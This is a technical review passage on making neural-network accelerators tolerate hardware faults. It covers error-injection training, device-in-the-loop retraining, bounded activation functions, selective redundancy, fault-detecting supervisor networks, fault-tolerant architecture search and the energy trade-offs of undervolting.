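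A network trained on a fixed error pattern can even become less accurate when the chip makes fewer errors. Raising the voltage removes some errors and adds none, yet the accuracy of a network trained this way without clipping fell from 92.1% to 85.9% when the error rate dropped from 2.5% to 1%. The network had come to depend on wrong bits, much as a retrained weight compensates for a missing neighbour. Networks trained on random patterns became more accurate as the error rate fell.

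Training with random bit flips also worked on error patterns measured in real memories. The researchers replayed these patterns in software, placing the weights at various positions in the memory. One chip had errors scattered almost at random, and a network trained with 2% random flips was 92.4% accurate on it with about 2.75% of bits wrong. A second chip had errors lined up in columns, mostly turning 0 into 1, and the same network was 92.7% accurate on it, but with only 1.08% of bits wrong. Errors in a column can hit the top bit of many weights at once, so the bit error rate understates the danger on such a chip.

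The same procedure works for stuck cells in hardware that multiplies inside its memory. The training program can draw a new random set of stuck cells for every forward pass. The most useful measure of success is yield, the share of chips that run the network accurately enough to be sold.

A broken computing unit can corrupt a whole output channel, so errors injected to simulate such faults need to match this pattern. In *FAT* (2020), a paper on FPGA-based accelerators, Zahid and colleagues therefore hold a whole channel at a constant value during training. Noto, whose master's thesis from Turin, *Improved robustness of FPGA dataflow accelerators for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), builds on this method, states that it improved worst-case accuracy and only slightly reduced accuracy when there were no faults.

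### Errors in activations

Activations are harder to protect than weights because new errors arise after every layer, and each layer passes its wrong values on to the next. Stutz and colleagues trained one network with errors in its weights, input images and activations. Its clean accuracy was 90.8%, compared with 95.4% when they injected errors only into the weights. Users whose chips have no faults also bear this loss of 4.6 points.

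Noto tried to reduce the amount of training needed by fine-tuning already trained networks instead of training new ones from scratch. A trained network can still fail to adapt if many errors are introduced at once, so Noto corrupts 1% of the activations in the first epoch and adds one percentage point in each later epoch until the rate reaches its target. The thesis also recommends leaving some training steps free of errors, because networks trained with faults at every step lose accuracy when no faults are present. Over many steps, this has much the same effect as the constant a. For example, if every step has errors in half of the epochs and every second step has them in the other half, three quarters of all steps are faulty, which corresponds to an a of 0.75.

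An error in Noto's model replaces the whole activation with a random value. On average, half the bits of a random value differ from the original, so corrupting 1% of activations makes about 0.5% of all activation bits wrong. The program sets the gradient to zero at every corrupted activation, whereas Stutz and colleagues let the gradient pass through corrupted weights. Both choices make sense because a weight with one flipped bit still depends on the intended weight, while a random activation carries no information about the value it replaced.

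The table gives the accuracy of a 4-bit MobileNetV1, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The columns differ in the share of activations that Noto corrupted during fine-tuning.

| Activations corrupted in the test | Ordinary training | Fine-tuned at 1% | Fine-tuned at 5% | Fine-tuned at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 92.9 |
| 1% | 80.5 | 93.0 | 93.6 | 92.9 |
| 5% | 10.0 | 26.6 | 88.9 | 92.1 |
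| 10% | 10.0 | 9.9 | 26.9 | 75.0 |

Fine-tuning at a 1% error rate is almost useless against 5% errors, but fine-tuning at 10% works well at every lower rate and reduces clean accuracy by only half a point. Someone who expects 5% errors would therefore do better to train for 10%. Clean accuracy falls further on harder tasks. For the same network on CIFAR-100, fine-tuning at 5% reduced it by 1.5 points according to one table in the thesis and by 4.9 points according to another.

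Some networks cannot tolerate fine-tuning at error rates this high. An 8-bit ResNet56, a 56-layer classifier, had a clean accuracy of 66.5% on CIFAR-100 after ordinary training and 65.5% after fine-tuning at a 3% error rate. Its accuracy fell to 10.6% after fine-tuning at 5%, and was close to chance at 10%. Noto attributes this to the network's depth, because errors can grow as they pass through many layers. Depth cannot be the whole explanation, since the 4-bit version of the same network still reached 62.3% after fine-tuning at 5%. The 8-bit networks were also usually more fragile than the 2-bit ones after ordinary training. Part of that difference comes from the fault model, because a random 2-bit value has a one in four chance of matching the original and so changing nothing, compared with one in 256 for an 8-bit value.

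Noto also ran two 2-bit networks on an FPGA board, with added circuits (the injector) that flipped chosen bits of the activations. When 3% of the injector's possible flips hit the top bit throughout CNV, a small convolutional network, fine-tuning raised accuracy on the board from 19.1% to 80.6%. For MobileNetV1, accuracy rose from 21.3% to 56.7%. According to the thesis, accuracy on the board and in simulation differed by under 0.5 points, but its tables contain differences of up to 0.8. Even 0.8 points is close agreement, but it mainly confirms that the simulation reproduces the board's arithmetic, because Noto had adapted the simulation to produce the same kind of errors as the injector. Radiation or a low supply voltage might produce other kinds.

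The fine-tuned networks used more of the FPGA than the ordinary ones. For example, the fine-tuned CNV used 20.7% of the lookup tables, compared with 15.7% for the ordinary version. The increase comes from the fault-injection circuits. Error-injection training itself needs no extra hardware and does not slow the network down.

### Putting the faulty device in the training loop

All these methods assume that someone can describe the errors well enough to imitate them. An alternative is to train with the faulty chip itself, so that its real errors occur during training. *Training for 'Unstable' CNN Accelerator*, an FPGA case study from 2018, proposed teaching a network the data and the accelerator's erratic behaviour together. It covered overclocked chips and soft errors, using software to simulate the soft errors, and found that retraining became critical at high error rates. *Resilient neural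 network training for accelerators with computing errors*, published by Xu, Xing and colleagues in 2019, addressed chips that make errors because their designers overclock them or run them close to the transistors' threshold voltage.

*R2F* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2021) extended this work to small devices that are too weak to train a network themselves. In each training step, a server sends the current 8-bit network to the device, which runs a batch of images through it and returns the output of every layer, including any errors. The server then computes the gradients from these outputs and updates the weights.

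The errors affect training through the gradient. For a weight in an ordinary layer, the gradient is the weight's input activation multiplied by the rate at which the loss changes with the layer's output. If a flipped bit turned an activation of 5 into 69, the server uses 69 in the gradient, so the update reflects what the device computed.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on five ImageNet classifiers, training for one epoch on 50,000 images. They flipped between one in a million and one in ten thousand of the bits in both weights and activations. The highest of these rates is a hundredth of the 1% that Stutz and colleagues' network tolerated, but that network had clipped weights and an easier task, and its errors occurred only in weight memory.

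Retraining improved top-5 accuracy by an average of 1.93 percentage points at the highest error rate at which the networks could still learn. Top-5 accuracy is the share of inputs for which the right label is among the network's five best guesses. Above that error rate, some networks failed to converge. The researchers suspect that these networks had reached the limit of their fault tolerance. Gradients computed from mostly wrong activations may also be useless for updating the weights.

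### The burden of sending every activation

Training on a remote device requires transferring a lot of data. The outputs of all ResNet50's layers take up 19 times as much space as the input images, or about 143 gigabytes for 50,000 images of the usual 224 × 224 pixels. Sending that much data would take more than two days at 5.76 megabits per second, the upload speed of one of the mobile connections that Xu and colleagues considered.

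Their compression method relies on most outputs being correct. The device runs each layer three times and takes a majority vote to estimate the correct output. It then sends only the differences between the faulty output and this estimate, which are mostly zeros and compress well. The server computes the correct outputs from the input images and adds the differences to approximate what the device produced. If fewer than 60% of a layer's outputs match the estimate, the device sends all the outputs instead of the differences.

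This reduced the average retraining time by 88% at an error rate of one bit in a million, by 73% at one in a hundred thousand and by 38% at one in ten thousand. The reduction is smallest at the highest error rate, where retraining is most useful. The method also requires access to the output of every layer, which many accelerators do not provide. A program can work around this by running each layer as a separate small network, though this is slower.

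### Repeating only the most fragile layers

The same majority vote can protect the network after training, but running every layer three times adds 200% to the computation. Xu and colleagues therefore also tested partial triple modular redundancy, which repeats only the layers where errors reduce accuracy most. Their program measures the accuracy with each layer protected in turn, keeps the best one protected, and searches for the next until it reaches the limit on extra computation. Choosing five of 50 layers this way takes 240 tests and about 64 minutes, while trying every combination would take 392 days.

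With one bit in ten thousand flipped, the average results of combining redundancy with retraining were:

| Extra computation | Gain in top-5 accuracy over retraining alone |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.01 points |
| 200% (all layers) | 4.97 points |

Partial protection thus provides 40% of the benefit with a quarter of the extra computation. Full protection with retraining gained 13.73 points over networks with neither retraining nor redundancy. This implies that retraining alone gained almost 9 points at this error rate. The average gain quoted above was only 1.93 points, so the two averages probably cover different networks or error rates.

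### When the real error statistics are needed

Xu and colleagues say they use the remote device because its errors are hard to predict. To test this, they retrained networks on a server, using error rates that differed from the device's. When the device had an error rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, training at 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ worked about as well as training with the device's own errors, while training at 10⁻⁶ helped little. Training at 5 × 10⁻⁵ for a device with a rate of 10⁻⁶ also helped little, but errors that rare hardly affect accuracy anyway.

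This experiment is weak evidence for keeping the device in the training loop, because Xu and colleagues simulated the accelerator. They used a Raspberry Pi, a small general-purpose computer, only to check that the communication worked. The simulated device made random bit flips that the server could have generated itself if it had known their rate. An engineer could estimate that rate from a few batches of images with known results, without sending activations for 50,000 images.

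The exact error rate seldom needs to be known if the error rate used in training is high enough. Knowing where the errors occur is more important, because a network trained for a faulty weight memory is not ready for a faulty activation memory, even on the same chip. In Stutz and colleagues' tests with 0.5% of activation bits flipped, clipping alone gave 78.4% accuracy. Training with weight errors raised this only to 80.2%, while training with activation errors raised it to 89.8%. The results for errors in the input images were similar.

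The size of the errors also matters. Clipping keeps the range of the weights small, which limits how much a flipped bit can change a weight. A stuck bit in a 32-bit running sum can cause much larger errors, like those that ruined Zhang and colleagues' speech network. The success of random bit error training in weight memories is therefore no evidence that it would cope with such faults. They require a bypass or a network structure that cuts off extreme values.

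Liu and colleagues object that there are far too many possible fault patterns to consider when designing a network. The results on real memories partly answer this objection, because a network does not have to be trained on every pattern if the patterns are of the same kind. In those tests, training for one chip's pattern had little advantage over training on random bit errors. It gave 92.6% accuracy with 2.5% of bits wrong, about the same as random-error training with per-layer clipping gave on a real chip with 2.75% wrong.

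Training with the real device is most justified for timing errors, which depend on the input and can change with temperature and age. Simulating them as random bit flips at a fixed rate leaves out the dependence on the input, while running the forward pass on the chip includes it automatically. *R2F* did not test this case, because its simulated errors were random and independent of the input.

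## Changing the network's structure to limit errors

Changing the network's structure can stop or weaken errors that are too large for training to handle. The changes range from putting an upper limit on the activation function's output, which is the simplest, to having a program design the whole network.

### Bounding the activations

ReLU has no upper limit, so it passes on a huge positive value unchanged. Suppose that a layer's activations never exceed 5 in normal use, and that two of them, a₁ = 4 and a₂ = 1, decide between labels A and B:

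score of A = 2a₁ + a₂ = 9

score of B = a₁ + 2a₂ = 6

Without a fault, the network outputs A. If a fault flips the bit worth 1,024 in a₂, the value changes from 1 to 1,025, and ReLU passes it on unchanged. The scores for A and B become 1,033 and 2,054, so the network outputs B.

A bounded activation function treats every value above a limit T as an error and either clips it to T or sets it to zero. With T = 5, clipping changes the faulty a₂ from 1,025 to 5, which gives scores of 13 for A and 14 for B, so the network still picks B. Zeroing gives 8 for A and 4 for B, so the network picks A again. The result is reversed for a fault in a₁, where clipping keeps A ahead by 11 to 7 and zeroing puts B ahead by 2 to 1. Zeroing is closer to the correct value when that value is small, and clipping is closer when it is large. Most activations are small because ReLU turns every negative sum into zero.

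*A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) describes a clipping method called Ranger. Each layer's limit is the largest activation recorded there when a fifth of the training images are run through the trained network. Finding the limits took about an hour for VGG16, the largest network tested, and doesn't change the weights. Ranger also applies these limits to the pooling layers that follow. Suppose a fault raises a pooled value from 2 to 1,026, and the next activation function has a limit of 1,000. Clipping only at that function would hardly reduce the error. Because the pooled value came from activations with a limit of 10, Ranger clips it to 10, which reduces the error from 1,024 to 8.

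In their main tests, Chen and colleagues flipped one random bit per run in the 32-bit intermediate results. Ranger reduced the share of these faults that changed the label from 14.92% to 0.44%, averaged over six image classifiers. In two networks that steer a car, it reduced the share of harmful faults from 24.98% to 0.49% in one, but only from 20.42% to 7.35% in the other, which calculates the steering angle with an arctangent that magnifies small errors.

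Accuracy without faults did not fall in any of the eight networks. VGG16 exceeded its limits on five of 50,000 new images. The number of arithmetic operations rose by 0.53% on average, and the average running time on a graphics processor rose by 2.4%, from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds.

A tighter limit stops more errors but also cuts off correct values. For a retrained version of the second steering network, Chen and colleagues lowered the limits to the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. The share of faults that turned the steering angle by more than 120 degrees fell from 2.23% to 0.27%. The root mean square error without faults rose 41%, from 6.07 to 8.57 degrees, although Chen and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as marginal.

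Hoang, Hanif and Shafique (2019), in *FT-ClipAct*, set out-of-range values to zero, although they call this clipping. To tune the limit for each layer, their program tries four values between zero and the largest normal activation, measures accuracy at several error rates, and repeats the search around the best value. This requires a small set of validation images but no training data. The best limit was always below the largest normal activation.

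Hoang and colleagues tested the method with flipped bits in the weight memory. At an error rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, AlexNet was 69.4% accurate on CIFAR-10 with the bounded function and 51.2% without it, compared with 72.8% without faults. The worst cases improved even more: at an error rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸, the worst error pattern reduced the unprotected network's accuracy to 13.7% but left the protected network close to its normal accuracy. They did not measure running time.

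### Zeroing or clipping

Chen and colleagues also tried zeroing on VGG-16 and rejected it because the network got three of five images wrong. Five images are too few to settle the question. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues compared the two methods on ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021). They used 500 patterns of weight faults, with 1,000 images each, and 100,000 patterns of activation faults.

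Ten weight faults made at least half of the unprotected networks' correct labels wrong. Zeroing reduced this share to about 1% or less in all three networks, while clipping was much less effective, especially in VGG-16 and AlexNet. A wrong weight corrupts many activations in a channel, and clipping leaves all of them at the maximum. When the faults hit single activations, clipping did almost as well as zeroing, except in AlexNet. Zeroing is therefore the better default, though it takes three operations in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, while clipping takes one.

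The limits can also help detect faults, because in these tests a single weight fault hardly ever changed a label unless some activation went out of range. On traffic-camera images, Geissler and colleagues found that bounding reduced dangerous mistakes, such as labelling a pedestrian as background, about as much as it reduced harmless ones.

*FitAct* (2021) extends the idea by giving each neuron its own limit and training these limits after the weights. It reports that VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 kept acceptable accuracy at an error rate of 10⁻⁵ with this method, whereas the network lost much of its accuracy above 10⁻⁶ with Hoang and colleagues' method and above 10⁻⁷ with Ranger. Hoang and colleagues had reported a large improvement for VGG-16 at 10⁻⁵, so the error rate at which a bound stops working depends on the details of the test.

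Many of the gains come from number formats with a very wide range. Geissler and colleagues used 32-bit floating-point numbers and found that nearly all the harmful weight faults were flips of the top exponent bit.

An 8-bit accelerator already clips each running sum to the range of its format. If an engineer sets that range to end at the largest normal activation, the chip does the same clipping as Ranger with no added overhead. Further protection could then come only from a tighter limit or from setting out-of-range values to zero. Chen and colleagues expect Ranger to help with 8-bit numbers but tested it only with 16-bit and 32-bit numbers.

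Zeroing should also help against broken MAC units, although the studies by Chen, Hoang, Geissler and their colleagues did not simulate an array of these units. In the speech network described earlier, four stuck units corrupted about 31 of the 2,000 outputs in each hidden layer. If the errors were large and positive, zeroing would remove those outputs, and networks of this kind tolerate losing far more outputs than that.

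### Adding redundancy inside the network

Copies of the most fragile parts of a network can catch errors that a bound misses because they stay within the normal range. In *Efficient Error-Tolerant Quantized Neural Network Accelerators*, Gambardella, Kappauf and colleagues (2019) triple individual channels instead of whole layers. Using an FPGA design with separate circuits for each layer, they held one output channel at a time at a fixed value and measured accuracy on 10,000 images.

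A digit classifier with only fully connected layers lost at most 0.09 percentage points. CNV, the small convolutional network that Noto later used, lost up to 10.8 points on CIFAR-10 from a single stuck channel. The researchers then calculated how many extra operations it would take to triple every channel whose failure costs more than a chosen amount:

| Version of CNV | At most 0.5 points lost | At most 1 point lost | At most 2 points lost |
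|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit weights, 1-bit activations | 173% | 130% | 50% |
| 1-bit weights, 2-bit activations | 186% | 168% | 109% |
| 4-bit weights, 4-bit activations | 180% | 160% | 105% |

Tripling everything adds 200% overhead. Selective copying saves little of that when the accuracy requirement is strict, because too many channels in the convolutional layers are fragile. None of the fully connected layers needed copies.

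When one unit computes several channels, the choice of which channels share it also affects worst-case accuracy. In CNV's first layer, with two channels per unit, Gambardella and colleagues raised the worst-case accuracy from 74.8% to 76.7% by pairing the channels differently. This adds no hardware, but finding the best grouping takes many tests. With four channels per unit, there are about 635,000 possible groups, which would take 59 hours to test on their FPGA.

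The last layer is a special case because its outputs are the scores themselves. Chen and colleagues found that bounding them did not help and suggested duplicating this layer, which produces only 0.0047% of the values in VGG16. Error-correcting output codes are an alternative. Instead of one score per label, the network answers a series of yes-or-no questions, and each label has its own pattern of answers. For four labels, the patterns could be:

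| Label | Pattern |
|---|---|
| A | 00000 |
| B | 00111 |
| C | 11100 |
| D | 11011 |

The code uses five outputs instead of four, and any two of its patterns differ in at least three places. If the correct answer is B and a fault flips the first output, the network produces 10111 instead of 00111. This differs from B's pattern in one place and from every other pattern in at least two, so the program still picks B.

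Tao Liu and colleagues proposed such codes in 2019 for stuck cells and varying resistances in resistive memory. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, the 2019 version uses patterns of different lengths and needs no separate decoding step. These codes work when only a few outputs are wrong, but a fault in an early layer can change many outputs at once, and the nearest pattern may then belong to another label.

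### A second network that looks for errors

*ESupNNet* leaves the original network unchanged and adds a small supervising network that uses the original network's final scores to predict whether a fault has corrupted the result. The method relies on labels having typical patterns of scores. In one example, a flipped bit made a digit classifier classify a 5 as a 7. For a real 7, the score for 6 is normally the lowest, but here it was among the highest.

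The supervising network for the ImageNet classifiers has layers of 1,000, 250, 100 and 1 neurons. It is trained on examples from the intact classifier and examples produced after software flips one bit in a weight or bias. Across five convolutional classifiers, it increased the number of weights by 0.3% to 1.1%, detected 91% to 95% of the wrong labels, and raised false alarms in 3% to 12% of the other cases.

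Half of the test cases contained an error, but errors are rare in service. If corrupted weights changed one label in a thousand, a million images run through ResNet-50 would produce about 920 correct alarms and 38,000 false ones. The suggested response to an alarm is to reload the weights and run the image again, which would add about 4% to the computation, plus the reloading time. Many systems could tolerate this. The true number of false alarms may be higher, because the tests left out images that the intact network misclassifies, and those may also have unusual scores.

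Reloading the weights repairs a soft error in them but not a permanent fault. If the fault is permanent, the supervisor would keep raising alarms, and the operator could at least infer that the chip needs testing.

### How FTT-NAS searches for a structure

Neural architecture search uses a program to choose a network's layers and connections. Ning and colleagues used it to look for structures that tolerate arithmetic errors and stuck weights, as modelled by their formulas.

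The search covers networks made of eight cells, which are small groups of layers. Normal cells keep the size of the image, and reduction cells shrink it. All cells of one type have the same design, so the program has to design only two. Each cell has six nodes. The first two hold the outputs of the two previous cells, and each of the other four adds together two inputs from earlier nodes. For every connection, the program picks one of 11 operations:

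- no connection, or a direct copy
- average or maximum pooling
- an ordinary convolution with 1 × 1, 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 filters
- a separable convolution with 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 filters, which filters each channel on its own and mixes the channels with 1 × 1 filters
- a dilated convolution with 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 filters, which spaces out the inputs of a filter to cover a larger area

Ning and colleagues estimate the number of possible structures as (11⁴ × 5!)⁴, or about 9.5 × 10²⁴.

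No one could train that many networks, so the program trains one super-network that contains weights for every operation on every possible connection. Each candidate uses part of these shared weights, so the program can test it without training it first. A small recurrent network, the controller, proposes candidates by choosing connections and operations one at a time.

Each epoch has two stages. In the first, the program uses 80% of the training images to update the shared weights, with the same mixture of clean and faulty loss as in error-injection training. In the second, it uses the other 20% to score candidates with a reward:

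R = (1 − α) × clean accuracy + α × accuracy under faults

It then updates the controller's weights θ:

θ ← θ + η (R − b) ∇ log π(s)

Here π(s) is the probability that the controller proposes structure s, ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, η is the learning rate, and b is a running average of earlier rewards. With α = 0.5, a candidate that is 80% accurate without faults and 60% accurate with them gets a reward of 0.7. The update makes the controller more likely to propose that structure again if b is below 0.7, and less likely if b is above 0.7.

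The search lasts 100 epochs. The program then takes one structure from the controller and trains only that structure for another 100 epochs, again with injected faults.

### Separating structure from training

Ning and colleagues also trained the standard networks with injected errors, so better training alone does not explain the advantage of the new structures. The next table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under arithmetic errors, where p_m is the error rate per multiply-accumulate operation. F-FTT-Net is the structure the search found for these errors.

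| Network | Weights (millions) | Operations (millions) | No errors | p_m = 10⁻⁴ | p_m = 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.16 | 1,110 | 79.2 | 60.6 | 11.3 |
| VGG-16 | 14.65 | 626 | 83.5 | 11.1 | 10.0 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 2.30 | 182 | 71.2 | 68.1 | 47.8 |
| F-FTT-Net | 0.65 | 245 | 88.6 | 86.2 | 51.0 |

At an error rate of 10⁻⁴, F-FTT-Net scored 18.1 points higher than MobileNet-V2 with less than a third as many weights, but it was already 17.4 points ahead without errors. Raising the error rate from zero to 10⁻⁴ lowered F-FTT-Net's score by 2.4 points and MobileNet-V2's by 3.1, so the main benefit of F-FTT-Net's structure is that it can still learn well when training includes many errors.

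The choice of error rates used in training may have exaggerated the gap. For each network, the researchers tried three rates and kept the highest one at which clean accuracy stayed above 50%. They therefore trained MobileNet-V2 at 3 × 10⁻⁴, though it might have kept more of its accuracy at 10⁻⁴. They trained VGG-16 at only 3 × 10⁻⁵, which helps explain its poor results at higher rates.

Structure alone did not help much. When Ning and colleagues ran the search and the final training without injecting errors, the resulting network was 22.8% accurate at a p_m of 10⁻⁵, compared with 63.4% for an ordinary ResNet-18.

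The comparison for stuck weights is fairer because each network was trained with 8% of its weights stuck. W-FTT-Net, the structure found for these faults, has a smaller and a larger version.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Operations (millions) | No faults | 4% stuck | 8% stuck | 12% stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.16 | 1,110 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 60.8 | 25.6 |
| VGG-16 | 14.65 | 626 | 91.1 | 82.6 | 58.5 | 28.1 |
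| MobileNet-V2 | 2.30 | 182 | 86.3 | 76.6 | 35.7 | 15.1 |
| W-FTT-Net, smaller | 2.71 | 919 | 90.8 | 86.2 | 69.6 | 38.4 |
| W-FTT-Net, larger | 10.78 | 3,655 | 92.1 | 88.8 | 79.3 | 54.2 |

With 8% of weights stuck, error-injection training raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 17.8% to 60.8%, a gain of 43 points. The smaller W-FTT-Net added another 8.8 points, but it had no advantage with 4% of weights stuck. Most of the improvement therefore came from training, and the new structure helped only at the higher fault rate.

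Part of that smaller gain comes from the search space rather than the search. Ning and colleagues also trained five structures picked at random from the same space. With 8% of weights stuck, two of them beat ResNet-18, reaching 63.6% and 64.0%, while W-FTT-Net reached 68.5% in this test. The search made a bigger difference for arithmetic errors. At 3 × 10⁻⁴, the best random structure reached 32.2% and F-FTT-Net reached 51.0%.

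### What makes a structure tolerant

For arithmetic errors, the search mostly chose separable and dilated convolutions. Ning and colleagues had expected this, because an output that depends on fewer operations has fewer chances to go wrong. The 3 × 3 convolution with 64 input channels described earlier takes 576 operations per output, whereas the first step of a separable convolution takes 9 per value and a 1 × 1 step takes 64. At a p_m of 10⁻⁴, the error rates are about 5.8%, 0.09% and 0.64%, respectively.

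For stuck weights, the search chose ordinary convolutions instead. Ning and colleagues hypothesize that this is because of the range of the weights, since a weight stuck at the top of a wide range is further from its correct value. In a test network, weights had an average magnitude of 0.036 in 3 × 3 convolutions, 0.112 in 1 × 1 convolutions and 0.140 in the filters that process one channel at a time. The hypothesis also fits the results of clipping weights during training.

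Adding channels, which increases how much a network can learn, also has different effects under the two fault models. It clearly helped against stuck weights in the larger W-FTT-Net. Under arithmetic errors, more channels also mean more operations per output and so more errors, so some intermediate number of channels is best.

The evidence on connections is weaker. The researchers built six networks that used only 5 × 5 separable convolutions, five with random connections and one with F-FTT-Net's connections. The best reached 77.5% at 10⁻⁴, compared with 86.2% for F-FTT-Net. This supports mixing different operations, but the paper gives only the best of the six results, so it does not show how much the connections contributed.

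### Predicting fault tolerance from the layout

Schorn and colleagues avoid fault injection during the search by estimating a network's sensitivity from its layout. Schorn, Elsken and colleagues (2019), in *Automated design of error-resilient and hardware-efficient deep neural networks*, add up one term for each layer:

sensitivity index = Σ λζ / n

Here n is the number of outputs of the layer. In a layer with few outputs, each one influences the answer more, so an error in it does more harm. The factor λ is 4 if the next layer uses maximum pooling and 1 otherwise, because pooling tends to keep values that are too high and discard correct ones. The factor ζ is 2 if the layer feeds an addition and 1 otherwise, because a sum is wrong if either input is wrong. A layer with 1,000 outputs normally adds 0.001 to the index, but adds 0.004 if the next layer uses maximum pooling.

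The search starts from 15 simple networks and runs for 300 generations. In each, a program changes some of the networks, for example by inserting a layer, removing filters or adding a connection. It calculates the sensitivity index, the number of operations, the data traffic and the memory bandwidth of the new versions, and trains only a promising selection. These inherit weights from their parents, which shortens the training. The program keeps every network that no other network beats on all objectives together. Four of the results for CIFAR-10 show the trade-offs:

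| Network chosen for | Sensitivity index (× 10⁻³) | Test error | Operations (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest sensitivity | 0.336 | 6.95% | 0.420 |
| Lowest validation error | 4.267 | 5.48% | 0.186 |
| Fewest operations | 1.750 | 6.54% | 0.049 |
| Best compromise | 0.970 | 5.72% | 0.127 |

To check the index, the researchers flipped 0.3% of the activation bits in 50 networks and counted how many labels changed. The correlation between this count and the index was 0.74 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on traffic signs, so the index explains roughly 55% and 80% of the variation. That is useful accuracy for a formula that uses neither weights nor images, but the formula ignores how accurate each network is. On traffic signs at low error rates, the most accurate network had fewer label changes than the one with the lowest index, perhaps because its answers had larger margins.

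FTT-NAS and Schorn and colleagues' method have not been evaluated on the same test. Schorn and colleagues' index counts additions as a weakness, while every cell in FTT-NAS combines its inputs by addition. Schorn and colleagues also did not train their networks with injected errors, and Ning and colleagues' results suggest that such training can change the ranking of structures. MobileNet-V2 was the most fragile of the three standard networks before error-injection training, but lost the least accuracy to arithmetic errors after it.

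All of these searches produced convolutional image classifiers. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, add the output of each block to its input, so an index that penalises additions may need recalibrating before it is useful for them.

### The price of a new structure

Preparing a bounded activation function takes about an hour, while searching for a network structure takes far longer. Schorn and colleagues trained each of their 50 selected networks for 200 epochs, a total of 10,000 epochs on top of the search itself. FTT-NAS needs about 200 epochs for one structure, though each epoch of the search also involves evaluating candidates. A manufacturer does this work once for all its chips, but it must also validate the new network and cannot reuse weights already trained for a standard network.

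Changing the structure may also reduce accuracy on chips without faults. F-FTT-Net is 88.6% accurate without errors, while an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 reaches 94.7%. The larger W-FTT-Net reaches 92.1% but needs 3.3 times as many operations as ResNet-18.

The structure also fits only the fault model used in the search. W-FTT-Net did well against two other kinds of weight fault, random bit flips and stuck single-bit cells, but the searches for weight faults and arithmetic errors favoured opposite types of convolution. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that different structures again might work better on chips that reuse their arithmetic units. In the weight-stationary array described earlier, the first step of a separable convolution with 64 channels would use only 64 of the 4,096 units in a 64 × 64 block, because each channel connects only to itself. If one of those units broke, it would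 ruin a whole channel for every image.

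## Accepting computing errors to save energy or gain speed

Engineers set a chip's voltage higher and its clock slower than most chips need most of the time. This safety margin allows for the slowest chips produced, hot weather, sudden drops in supply voltage and years of ageing, but it uses extra energy or reduces speed whenever the chip runs. If a network tolerates some wrong results, a designer can reduce the margin, or go beyond it and deliberately accept errors that a defect-free chip would not otherwise make.

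Research on this trade-off uses the word "precision" in two senses. *Training for 'Unstable' CNN Accelerator* uses it for the share of correct predictions. In the terms "low-precision" and "mixed-precision", it refers to the number of bits used to store each number. Low-precision accelerators use few bits, and mixed-precision accelerators use different numbers of bits in different layers. Cutting a network from 8 bits to 4 therefore halves its precision in the second sense but may barely reduce its share of correct predictions.

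### What a lower voltage saves

Each time a wire charges and discharges, it uses an energy of

E = C V²

where C is the wire's capacitance and V is the supply voltage. Lowering V from 1.0 to 0.8 volts reduces this switching energy to 0.8² = 0.64 of its former value, a saving of 36%. Transistors also leak current when they are idle. Leakage energy grows with the time a task takes, so a slower clock cancels part of the saving.

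A lower voltage also slows the circuit. If delay is proportional to 1/(V − Vₜ), with a threshold Vₜ of 0.3 volts, the delay rises by 40% as the voltage falls from 1.0 to 0.8 volts. If the slowest path through a circuit takes 80% of the clock period at 1.0 volts, the voltage can fall to 0.86 volts before this path fills the whole period, which saves 26% of the switching energy without causing errors. Lowering the voltage further to 0.8 volts at the same clock speed saves ten more percentage points, but every calculation that uses a path longer than 71% of the period at full voltage then comes out wrong. Only those last ten points require a network that tolerates errors. Published savings often combine the two parts, so they depend heavily on the choice of baseline.

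### Why errors rise so steeply

Most additions finish early because their carries are short. Adding 1 to 00000100 changes one bit, whereas adding 1 to 01111111 sends a carry through seven positions. As the voltage falls, the rare long carries fail first, and at slightly lower voltages many ordinary ones fail too. An addition is particularly slow when it changes the sign of a running sum, because all the sum's upper bits change at once. *READ* (2023) finds that a small set of input patterns causes most of an accelerator's timing errors. It therefore reorders the multiply-accumulate operations in a convolution so that these patterns occur less often. The order does not affect the final sum, so reordering does not change accuracy when there are no errors.

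Memory cells, by contrast, fail when the supply voltage drops below the minimum each cell needs, which varies because of small manufacturing differences. As the voltage is lowered, the few weakest cells fail first, then most of them. *Flip-and-Patch* (Toca-Díaz, Hernández Palacios and colleagues, 2024) and *Shift-and-Safe* (Toca-Díaz, Gran Tejero and Valero, 2024), both from the University of Zaragoza, report the share of faulty activations, meaning 16-bit memory words with at least one bad cell. The last column below applies the square law to the same voltages.

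| Supply voltage | Faulty activations | Switching energy relative to 0.60 V |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 V | 0.005% | 93% |
| 0.56 V | 0.1% | 87% |
| 0.54 V | about 1% | 81% |
| 0.53 V | 6.9% | 78% |
| 0.52 V | 23.8% | 75% |
| 0.51 V | 55.9% | 72% |

The figures down to 0.54 volts come from measurements on an FPGA. That chip stopped working at lower voltages, so the researchers extended the fault maps with a statistical model. Between 0.54 and 0.51 volts, energy falls by 11% and the number of faulty activations grows fiftyfold. A better defence against errors therefore allows the voltage to be lowered by only a few hundredths of a volt.

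### Dropping the next product

*ThUnderVolt* (Zhang, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2018) is a design meant to keep a large systolic array running despite frequent timing errors. It uses Razor flip-flops, storage elements that sample a result at the clock tick and again half a cycle later. If the two samples differ, the first was taken too early.

The usual response is to repeat the calculation, which works for a processor but not for an array with 65,536 units. If each unit is late once in 100,000 operations, the chance that at least one is late in a given cycle is

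1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)^65,536 ≈ 48%

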